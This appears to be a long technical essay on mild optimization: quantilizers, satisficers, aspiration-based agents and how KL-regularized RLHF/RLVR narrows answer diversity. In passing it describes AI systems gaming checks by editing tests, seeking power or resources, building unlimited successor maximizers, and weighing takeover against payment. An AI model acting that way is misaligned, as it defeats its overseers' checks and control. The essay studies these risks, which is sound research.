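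If a language model chooses each token from the top half of the base distribution, a 100-token answer can become 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times likelier. The quantilizer should therefore rank whole answers, or whole plans if it acts over many steps. But then it has little freedom at each step. If a 1,000-step plan can become at most 148 times likelier, each step can become only about 0.5% likelier on average.

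Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal policies relax this by assuming more about the hidden cost. Each state of the world has its own unknown penalty, and the total cost is the sum of the penalties of the states the agent passes through, with later ones counting for less. If the base policy's expected penalty is at most η, the policy with the best guarantee maximizes

E[reward] − η × max (time spent in a state / time the base spends there)

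where the maximum is over all states and the times have the same discounting. The cap then applies to how often the agent is in each situation, however many steps it took to get there. If the base spends a millionth of its time in a state where a user's files are gone, an agent with a cap of 100 spends at most one ten-thousandth of its time there. Kosoy also gives an algorithm that finds such a policy efficiently when the designers know how the environment works. This resembles the penalty on visited states that worked best for Laidlaw and colleagues, but with a strict limit on the ratio.

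The assumption that costs add up state by state can fail. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin flip, so no single trade can be more than twice as likely as under the base. If another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs them as a program, the agent could still write a dangerous program over a million trades. The designers could prevent this by including the whole history of trades in the state, but that brings back the strict cap on entire plans.

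### Successors and short programs

Many methods of limiting an agent fail if the agent can build another agent without the limit. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI reports Taylor's reply that people rarely hand their decisions to a powerful maximizer, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour will rarely do so either.

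The reply works only if delegation is rare under the base. Software engineers run optimizers every day, and a model trained on their work would give this substantial probability. If the base were equally likely to build a maximizer or a quantilizer, the agent would tend to build the maximizer, because it would usually earn a higher proxy reward. The base itself would then have a high hidden cost, which no choice of q could offset.

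A more general objection is that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to an ordinary optimizer that can output only a few bits. Suppose the base favours strategies with short descriptions, so that each n-bit strategy has a base probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ then scores about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer with about n bits of output can do roughly as well as the quantilizer by picking from a fixed pseudorandom list of strategies drawn from the base. About one in every 2ⁿ entries is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such entry is usually near position 2ⁿ, and naming it takes about n bits. The critic who made this argument concluded that quantilizers fail, because safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it inadequate.

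The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of extra bits, and q = 0.0067 corresponds to only 7.2 bits, so the constant could easily be larger. It also assumes that the base favours short programs, but a base of human behaviour can give a short, dangerous program almost no probability. Most importantly, the equivalence is about how much proxy reward the two agents can earn, while the cap is meant to limit harm. If the highest-scoring short strategy is harmful, the optimizer uses it every time, while the quantilizer uses it at most 1/q times as often as the base does.

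## Satisficing and aspiration-based agents

A quantilizer limits its optimization by choosing at random among the better actions its base distribution would produce. An agent could also do so by stopping once it finds a good enough option. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in 1956. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with someone who quickly finds a good enough solution instead of searching exhaustively for the best one. Simon was describing people, whereas Taylor and colleagues at MIRI called for research on mild optimization in 2016 because an AI system that keeps searching for a slightly higher score may find a harmful way to get it.

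### Three agents with one threshold

Researchers use the word "satisficer" for agents that behave quite differently from one another. Suppose an office robot has to make ten paperclips by the evening, and its owner considers a plan good enough if it has at least a 90% chance of success. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. A chance-maximizer picks the plan most likely to succeed. A random satisficer draws a plan at random from the base distribution, restricted to those that are good enough.

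| Plan | Base probability | Chance of success | Satisficer | Chance-maximizer | Random satisficer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the job for tomorrow | 20% | 0% | never | never | never |
| Run the machine | 70% | 95% | possible | never | 87.5% |
| Run the machine and count twice | 10% | 99% | possible | never | 12.5% |
| Seize the building's power supply and guard the machine | 1 in a million | 99.9% | possible | always | 1 in 800,000 |

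An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a target picks an extreme plan because success is never quite certain. A robot with a target of ten paperclips gains nothing from an eleventh, but it can always put more effort into making sure of the first ten. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) describes such an agent as obsessively counting the paperclips it already has.

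The satisficer has a different problem because its definition doesn't specify which acceptable plan it will choose. If any plan passes the threshold, the best plan does too, so a maximizer also counts as a satisficer. Only the random satisficer gives the extreme plan a known, small probability, which comes from the base distribution.

What the threshold applies to also matters. An agent that wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips would accept a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101, because the expected number is 10. One of Armstrong's readers suggested ignoring every paperclip after the ninth, which makes that gamble nearly worthless. But the agent is then maximizing a bounded utility, so it has the same reason to keep counting as an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the threshold.

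### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself is about as dangerous as a maximizer. A maximizer for some goal achieves at least as much of it, in expectation, as an otherwise identical satisficer. So if a satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its threshold, and rewriting itself is simple, its easiest option may be to become a maximizer, which would then work out the strategy.

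A reader provided an example in which an agent can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, for expected winnings of only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse, for expected winnings of 9. Sally therefore has reason to turn herself into a maximizer before the toss.

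Her difficulty comes from deciding one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the first prize and remain a satisficer. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. That is true here only because her target equals the best available result. If her target were 8.5, both strategies would meet it and she would not need to change. So a satisficer may become a maximizer, and it has a positive reason to do so when its target is demanding or careful planning is hard.

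One fix is to require the agent to stay above its threshold in the future, but Armstrong points out that it could then blind itself or switch itself off, since an agent that learns nothing new never has to lower its expectations. Another reader thought the agent was more likely to build a maximizing assistant, which would carry on after the satisficer had finished, than to rewrite itself. Like a quantilizer, a random satisficer rarely builds such an assistant if doing so is rare under its base distribution.

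### Where the proposals coincide

When the reward is simply pass or fail, the random satisficer, the quantilizer and the KL-regularized optimum can all be the same distribution. Let passing answers have a reward of 1 and failing answers 0, and let p be the pass rate, the total base probability of the passing answers. The KL-regularized optimum is then

passing answers: π0(y) / [p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β)]

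failing answers: π0(y) exp(−1/β) / [p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β)]

As β goes to zero, exp(−1/β) does too, so each passing answer ends up with probability π0(y)/p and each failing answer with zero.

A quantilizer with q = p includes every passing answer and no others, so it also gives each of them probability π0(y)/p.

The random satisficer can draw from the base until an answer passes. The chance that it stops at a particular passing answer y is

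π0(y) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = π0(y)/p

because the series adds up to 1/p. All three are the base distribution conditioned on passing, so they share the quantilizer's cap of 1/p.

In the three-answer example, suppose an answer passes if its reward is at least 1. A fails, B and C pass, and p is 0.4, so the conditioned distribution gives B 75% of the time and C 25%. With pass/fail rewards, the KL-regularized optimum passes 64% of the time at β = 1 and 99.993% of the time at β = 0.1.

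For rewards that a program checks, then, people who favour a quantilizer with q = p and people who favour a vanishing KL penalty want the same behaviour. But that behaviour is only as safe as the check. Suppose a base model solves a programming task properly once in 1,000 attempts and edits the tests once in 1,000 attempts, and both pass. Half of the answers conditioned on passing then cheat, however small β is, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the base model.

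With graded rewards, the KL-regularized optimum always gives C as β goes to zero, while the random satisficer still gives B three times as often as C. If C really is better, the satisficer gives up reward by choosing B. A threshold is therefore a hedge, and it makes most sense when differences between scores above it mean little. Raising the threshold doesn't help if the proxy is heavy-tailed, since the highest scores would then mostly be errors.

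### Aiming for an amount

Some goals are to reach a certain amount of something, not to get as much of it as possible. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents for such goals, which it calls aspirations. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen value.

An agent can meet a target for the expected value of a quantity and still cause extreme outcomes, because the target doesn't limit the spread of outcomes. One easy way to meet it would be to randomize between the plan that maximizes the quantity and the plan that minimizes it, with odds that give the right average. In SatisfIA's example, an agent that has to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level chooses at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

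SatisfIA's algorithm looks for intermediate actions instead. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still reach from each situation and after each action. In a two-step example based on the project's shopping scenario, an agent wants an expected 2.5 apples. It can walk to the market, where it can buy 3 or 6 apples. It can take the bus, which gets there before closing time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. It can also stay at home. Walking allows an expected total between 3 and 6, the bus allows 2 to 4, and staying at home gives 0.

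The target of 2.5 lies within the bus's range of 2 to 4, so the agent can take the bus. The target is a quarter of the way up that range, and the agent keeps that relative position when it arrives. If it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, which it meets by buying 6 apples with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. If it misses the market, its target is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, the original target. Keeping the relative position always meets the original target on average, because the range for an action is the average of the ranges of the situations it can lead to, plus whatever the agent gains on the way.

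The agent could also have mixed two actions, walking to buy 3 apples with probability 5/6 and otherwise staying at home. It would again expect 2.5 apples, but the variance would be 1.25 instead of the bus plan's 4.25, so this plan is more predictable.

A maximizer usually has only one best plan, but an agent with an aspiration has many that succeed and can choose among them for safety. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) suggests several criteria for this choice, including how much disorder the agent could cause from its new position if it malfunctioned, and the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. RLHF trades reward against KL divergence, whereas this agent meets its goal first and uses the divergence to choose among the ways of meeting it. That choice doesn't require deciding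 how much reward a nat of divergence is worth.

Simple criteria can fail badly, though. In an example from SatisfIA, an agent needs 14 apples within a week and can harvest at most six a day. A criterion meant to keep its targets moderate makes it harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A criterion meant to keep its daily harvest moderate makes it do nothing for the first four days and harvest six on each of the last two. Both criteria look only one step ahead, so the project recommends criteria that take later actions into account. It also advises against strictly minimizing any of them, since that would again mean optimizing an imperfect measure.

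Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper could aim for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The target can also be an interval. Satisficing is the case where the interval's upper end is the highest total the agent can reach. As the agent passes the interval down through its plan, the interval may shrink away from that maximum, so later decisions can be milder than a satisficer's.

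The guarantee assumes that the agent has a correct model of the world, and it covers only the quantities in the target. SatisfIA also leaves aside the possibility that the agent gets something else to do the maximizing.

### Letting uncertainty set the limit

Designers need some basis for choosing thresholds, β and q. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes deriving the degree of optimization from uncertainty about the proxy. The designers describe how the true value might differ from the proxy, and the agent chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst-case value across those possibilities.

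An agent that maximizes its worst-case reward optimizes as far as the designers' knowledge allows. Suppose the designers trust the rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, but C might be worth anything from −3 to 2. Always choosing B then gives the best worst case, a guaranteed 1. If C were certain to be worth at least 1.5, always choosing C would be best.

Gillen's version also includes a base distribution over plans. The solution keeps some of those plans and scales up their probabilities by the same factor, so it resembles a quantilizer that ranks plans by a cautious estimate of their value. The agent's uncertainty about values stays fixed while it operates, so it can't become certain that it has found the true reward and then maximize that. But the designers must describe the possible errors in advance, which is at least as hard as choosing q. The design also has the quantilizer's difficulty with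 long plans.

### A threshold for harmlessness

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies satisficing to language models as they generate text, without further training. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold.

To see whether a threshold makes sense, the researchers generated 20 answers to each test prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which the researchers took as evidence that −12 is enough. That threshold seems too lax for a safety requirement, since up to a tenth of the accepted answers could still be harmful.

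At each token, SITAlign maximizes expected helpfulness minus β times the KL divergence from the base, provided that expected harmlessness reaches the threshold. The solution has the familiar form

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp([helpfulness + λ × harmlessness]/β)

where y is now the next token. The weight λ is zero if the threshold is already met, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. SITAlign estimates λ, because finding it exactly would take too long.

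With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate on helpfulness for a set of safety prompts was 22.3% better than that of a leading method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. With humour as the second reward, the improvement was about 10%. The weighted-sum method did better on the second reward in these tests, so part of SITAlign's gain came from accepting less of that reward. A weighted sum with the right λ for each situation would give the same optimum, so the threshold is mainly a convenient way to set the weights.

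The threshold also applies to an average, so a model would pass if 90% of its answers scored −6 and 10% scored −36, for an average of −9. The method still maximizes helpfulness, with a KL penalty. The researchers leave open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

### Keeping options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a reason to doubt that a threshold removes an agent's incentive to gather resources, even though the agent can stop once it has enough. Its main example is Pac-Man, who can go left and die immediately or go right and later reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities are 10 for dying, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, so he prefers to die. Swapping the utilities of dying and the cherry makes him prefer the cherry, and swapping those of dying and the apple makes him prefer the apple. Each goal that favours death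 therefore has two rearranged versions that favour survival.

The general theorem applies to any decision rule that we can redirect in this way by changing its goal. Suppose n different swaps each turn every goal under which the rule favours a smaller set of outcomes into one under which it favours a larger set, and no two of the resulting goals are the same. Then, among all rearrangements of a given goal, the rule favours the larger set under at least n times as many as it favours the smaller set. Staying alive and keeping resources usually make more outcomes possible, so the rule favours doing both under most rearrangements.

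This argument doesn't require maximization. Suppose Pac-Man picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 8. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes, he dies under two and survives under four. If he accepts anything worth at least 5, he dies half the time under four of the assignments and never under the other two. He dies with an average probability of one third in both cases, so lowering the threshold doesn't change his average chance of survival.

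The argument depends on the agent choosing among outcomes. It fails for a Pac-Man who presses buttons at random, because a ghost would probably catch him early. It also fails for a rule that no change of goal can redirect, such as always going left. An imitator is close to such a rule, because it mostly does what its demonstrator did, whatever goal we give it. A random satisficer with a human base is also partly insensitive to its goal, but becomes less so as the pass rate falls.

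Heitzig replies that he doesn't recommend satisficers or quantilizers, and that agents should choose among acceptable plans using explicit safety criteria instead of chance. He also suspects that the counting argument assumes a random choice of plan, but this seems mistaken, since the argument counts goals, not plans, and applies to maximizers as well. His main point still holds, because a criterion that penalizes control over resources doesn't depend only on how well a plan serves the goal, so the theorem needn't apply to an agent that uses one. The remaining difficulty is measuring control well in a complicated world, where Heitzig thinks even counting the reachable states may be intractable.

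The theorem is also weaker than its title may suggest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. Still, anyone who expects a threshold alone to keep an agent modest needs a further reason.

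### Diminishing returns

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, written for the research organisation Forethought, propose leaving the agent a maximizer and changing how much it values extra resources. Their suggested utility for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

which rises quickly at first and never reaches 1. A larger α makes the agent more averse to risk. They hope that if an AI turns out to have the wrong goals, it will prefer a likely modest payment to an uncertain attempt to take over.

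With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the agent a vast fortune and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its expected utility is about 0.5. Suppose the agent also believes there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × [1 − exp(−0.01x)] > 0.5

and $394 is enough. An agent that valued each dollar equally would demand almost the whole fortune. At α = 0.000001 the necessary payment is about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be affordable for very capable systems.

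This works like a soft threshold and has the chance-maximizer's weakness. Once the possible gains are large, the agent cares almost entirely about the probability of getting them. If it thinks a rebellion is 99.9% likely to succeed and payment only 99% likely, no payment will persuade it. Too much risk aversion also causes trouble. An agent with α = 1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Thornley and MacAskill accept the first limitation and aim the proposal at earlier systems that aren't sure they could win.

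In an exchange with readers, Forethought contrasts the proposal with quantilizers, noting that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility and that training a quantilizer is an open problem. Developers can already quantilize single answers by sampling, so the training problem applies mainly to agents that carry out long tasks. A risk-averse agent also needs no base distribution, so developers don't have to find a good one, but without one nothing keeps the agent's ordinary behaviour familiar. One reader hoped that diminishing returns would stop an AI from using up the world's resources to become very sure it had finished a task. Diminishing returns would stop it only if it valued the resources more than the extra certainty, and an AI that cares only about finishing the task has no reason to save them.

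## Effects on the diversity of answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model give the same few answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) reported that models trained with RLHF gave less varied outputs than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have since found similar losses of diversity after RLVR. These losses are a reason not to want the KL-regularized optimum only if the optimum itself lacks variety. If the optimum is varied but training fails to reach it, better training would restore the diversity.

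### Measuring variety among correct answers

Counting a model's different answers can mislead. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise gives one of ten wrong answers. If training makes it right every time, the count falls from eleven to one, but its users lose nothing.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark that avoids this problem. Each task has many correct solutions, and a program both checks an answer and identifies which solution it uses. In some domains, such as colouring a graph or choosing ingredients for a snack, different solutions are different answers. In others, such as algebra, they are different routes to the same answer.

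The benchmark uses three measures. The first, pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. For a model that is right with probability P each time, this is 1 − (1 − P)^K. The second, distinct@K, is the average number of different correct solutions in K attempts. Both can rise while variety falls, simply because the model is right more often. The third measure therefore looks only at correct answers:

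PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity, and it is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. It is 0 if they always use the same one, 0.5 if they split evenly between two, and 0.18 if they split 9 to 1.

When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms in five domains, PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 cases. The model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

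Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured each of 128 graphs eight times. All 1,024 colourings were valid, but each set of eight contained an average of only 1.16 different ones. In several domains, even 512 attempts per problem missed most of the known solutions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company trained this model, so we can't tell from this result whether a KL-regularized objective caused the repetition.

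### What the optimum keeps and loses

The KL-regularized optimum gives some probability to every answer that the base model might give, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularization therefore prevents collapse. But the probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use the odds formula to show how small in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Suppose two answers are equally common under the base model and one has a reward 0.5 higher. With β = 0.05, the optimum makes that answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. A sample of 10,000 answers would probably not include the lower-reward one.

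When two answers have equal rewards, β has no effect on their odds, as in the coin-flip example, so base odds of 9 to 1 stay 9 to 1 at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because training never makes the rarer answer more common relative to the other.

Between these two cases, β determines whether the optimum favours a common answer or a rarer, better one. The two are equally likely when

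r₂ − r₁ = β [ln π0(y₁) − ln π0(y₂)]

In one simulation, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and the other, about 6.7 times rarer, has a reward of 1. The formula gives β = 0.132 as the point where the two are equally likely, and the optimum does switch from favouring the common answer to favouring the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.05, the better answer is about 22 times as likely as the common one.

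The two causes have different consequences for RLHF and RLVR. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so with a small β the optimum of RLHF can be very narrow even when the base model is varied. In RLVR with pass/fail rewards, all correct answers keep their base proportions, so at every positive β the optimum has exactly the same PCMD as the base model and preserves any narrowness the base model already had. The falls in PCMD that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured therefore can't be a property of the optimum. They calculate PCMD only for problems with enough correct answers, so the set of problems shifts somewhat as accuracy changes, but this is unlikely to explain such large and common falls.

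### How training loses more

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way training updates a model. They consider a model that chooses directly among a few answers and follows the gradient of its average reward, with no penalty. The log-odds of answer i against answer j then change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the model's average. Two correct answers have the same a, so the likelier one gains faster, which makes it likelier still.

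For example, suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer starts at 50%. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer falls to 1%, the split between the correct answers shifts from 60/40 to about 83/17. This happens even without exploration problems or sampling noise.

Sinha and colleagues' claim that regularization doesn't change this result is too strong. A KL penalty lowers the net reward of an answer that has become too common relative to the base model, which pushes its probability back down. But the push is weak when β is small. At β = 0.001, the change from 60–40 to 83–17 creates a difference in net reward of only about 0.001, which noise in training could easily hide.

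An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training runs can miss the optimum. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With the usual KL penalty, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum never makes the rarer of two equally rewarded answers the more common one, so any run that settled on 2 missed it.

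*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines which model the KL penalty selects when many are equally good. With pass/fail rewards, the selected model approaches the base model conditioned on passing as the weight of the KL penalty approaches zero (see the comparison of satisficers and quantilizers). Dymetman calls this limiting distribution the filtered model.

A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman's example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of last token can depend only on the middle token, not on the first token, which it has to match. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

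Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the model's limited memory. That explains why the model stopped producing sequences like 010 and 121 together, but not why it went from three sequences to one. A model that copies its first token twice can produce 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions and always pass. It is closer to the base than a model that produces only 000, so it scores higher on the objective for every positive β, and the gradient method must have got stuck. Dymetman finds the same problem when the model has enough memory to represent the filtered model. Training still leads to collapse at small β, but much less if it starts from a solution found with a larger β.

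The other way to use this restricted model isn't obviously better for users. The version that best covers the filtered model, by Dymetman's preferred measure, produces a valid sequence only 39% of the time, so someone who needs just one valid sequence would be better off with the collapsed model.

Limited ability can also make the best model reachable under the objective much narrower than the exact optimum. Suppose the base model uses two methods equally often, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. As β shrinks toward zero, the exact optimum approaches a 53 to 47 split between them and avoids every failed attempt. A real model usually can't foresee which attempts will fail, so it can only choose between the methods. Its best strategy multiplies the odds of the better method by exp(0.1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.01. The path-finding networks in the discussion of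 base distributions followed the same rule.

### Six penalties and a replay buffer

If training narrows the model more than the optimum requires, a stronger KL penalty might help. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, using penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They compared the penalty with their own method, replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds during training. The model then trains equally on all the stored solutions for a problem, however often it found each one.

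The table gives their results for the strongest penalty in two domains.

| Domain | Method | pass@8 | PCMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snack planning | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| Snack planning | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| Algebra | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

In snack planning, the penalty did better than replay on both measures. The untrained model already had a PCMD of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved a lot of variety. In algebra, the penalty kept slightly more variety than replay, but the model trained with it solved only about a quarter as many problems. In graph colouring, none of the six penalty coefficients matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety.

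The formula for the optimum may explain why the same coefficient can do so well in one domain and so badly in another. With rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. This raises a base model's accuracy from 50% to 97%, but from 0.1% to only 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of about 0.20. That is close to the algebra result, though the calculation assumes that the model reached the optimum and that all the problems were equally hard.

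Dymetman recommends choosing the pass rate μ that we want and working out β from it:

β = 1 / (ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − p)/p])

where p is the base model's pass rate. A target of 90% needs β = 0.23 if the base passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. This is easier to interpret than a bare coefficient. But when p is tiny, even the right β leaves training with the problem of finding correct answers in the first place.

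### Other divergences

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes keeping a penalty but changing how it measures distance. Forward KL averages over the base model's answers instead of the trained model's, so the penalty for making an answer much less likely is no longer small, and it becomes infinite if the answer's probability falls to zero. Another option, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each model with the average of the two. According to Dymetman, these alternatives significantly improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k.

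GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that forward KL protects variety in general. They show that a forward KL penalty gives the optimum

π(y) = β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards still keep their base odds, so 9 to 1 stays 9 to 1. The formula does treat unequal rewards differently, though. For the two equally common answers whose rewards differ by 0.5, with β = 0.05, the weaker answer keeps a probability of about 4.8%, compared with one in 22,000 under the usual penalty. The same β doesn't mean the same strictness for both penalties, but the forward penalty clearly reduces an answer's probability more gradually as its reward falls. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether we want the weaker answer at all.

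These penalties also don't reliably prevent collapse over long runs. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained two families of models with five methods, including one with a KL penalty and one with a Jensen-Shannon penalty. With all five, accuracy improved for a long time and then dropped abruptly. They also proved that, under either penalty, the optimum moves toward a single strategy when the difference in reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β.

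Another approach is to choose the desired distribution first and train toward it directly. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) aim for the filtered model. The usual KL divergence to this target is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer, so they use a family of divergences that ranges from forward KL to the usual KL. This lets a developer trade accuracy on each attempt against coverage of more solutions. On a benchmark of theorems in the proof language Lean, their method had the best coverage of the methods they compared.

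*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match a target distribution only within each group of answers it samples. An answer's target share is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α is a fixed temperature. The base model's probabilities don't enter this target, so equally good answers in a group get equal shares. On hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes between cities, the method reached 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. This suggests that variety during training helps a model find better solutions, which would be useful even to someone who wants only one answer.

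### Making rare good answers common

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the base model's proportions among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues think these proportions are part of the problem, and change the reward to remove them. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for good answers and finds z, the good answer that the base model gives most often. Every good answer y then gets the reward

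r(z) + β [ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the formula for the optimum, the added term cancels the base model's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. With β = 0.05 and base odds of 9 to 1, a bonus of only 0.11 makes the rarer answer as likely as the more common one.

In the experiment with random numbers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still followed the required format. With models that design drug molecules, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules for the same number of evaluations. On one task, the average rose from 6,569 to 6,834. The molecules weren't more varied in their broad structure, so MARA mostly produced more variants of the same kinds.

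Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often it appears in the current group of samples. This removes the advantage of being common, so the model learns to give answers in proportion to their rewards. In a simulated grid with several equally good destinations, a model trained with GRPO went mostly to one of them, while a model trained with the corrected version visited them all. Giving answers in proportion to their rewards suits cases where only a few answers score well. If one answer is worth 1 and a hundred others are worth 0.5, the model gives the best one about 2% of the time.

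All these methods give up some of the protection that the base model provides. Suppose a program passes its tests by editing them, and the base model writes such a program once in a billion attempts. The ordinary optimum keeps it extremely rare compared with a correct solution that the base model writes once in ten attempts. MARA would make the two equally likely if training ever sampled the test-editing program. Replay would also train on them equally if the checker accepted both as separate solutions. Treating passing answers equally therefore makes sense only when the check is reliable enough that an unusual answer that passes is probably legitimate.

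### Sameness in open-ended writing

Writing has no checker for whether answers are correct or really different from each other. To study writing, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on users' requests with one reward model and tested it on creative questions with another. RLOO in the table is a standard training algorithm, like GRPO.

| Model | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
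| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training made the wording more varied and the meaning about 12% less varied. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, given a standard error of about 0.25. Counting only repeated phrases would have suggested that training increased diversity. MARA had the highest rewards and, with forward KL, the most kinds of answer, but it didn't restore the variety of meaning. The losses here are small, perhaps because earlier training had already narrowed the chat model's answers.

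Raters may be one cause of sameness in answers. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper on a prompting method, argues that raters tend to prefer typical text, and that RLHF turns this preference into repetition. A slight preference would be enough to cause this. Suppose two stories are equally good, the base model writes the familiar one nine times as often, and raters choose the familiar one 51.1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward difference of 0.044. With β = 0.02, the optimum multiplies the 9-to-1 odds by another 9, so the familiar story becomes 81 times as common as the other.

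In this case, training that gets closer to the optimum would make the repetition worse, because the optimum itself favours familiar answers. Familiarity raises an answer's probability twice, once through the base distribution and again through the ratings. A larger β reduces the second effect but can't bring the odds below the base distribution's 9 to 1. A developer who wants more even odds has to correct the ratings or choose a different target.

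### Which losses matter

An equally good alternative matters only when the first answer doesn't suit the user, as the example of two users' tastes showed. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by collecting eight answers to a task and then making an option unavailable, such as an ingredient or a colour. Eight copies of one almond recipe, for example, would all fail if there were no almonds. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer among the eight that still worked.

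Losing alternative ways to reach the same algebra answer matters less, unless the user is a student who didn't follow the first explanation. The paper also points out that an unusual solution may be risky or costly even if it passes the check, so a higher PCMD isn't always better.

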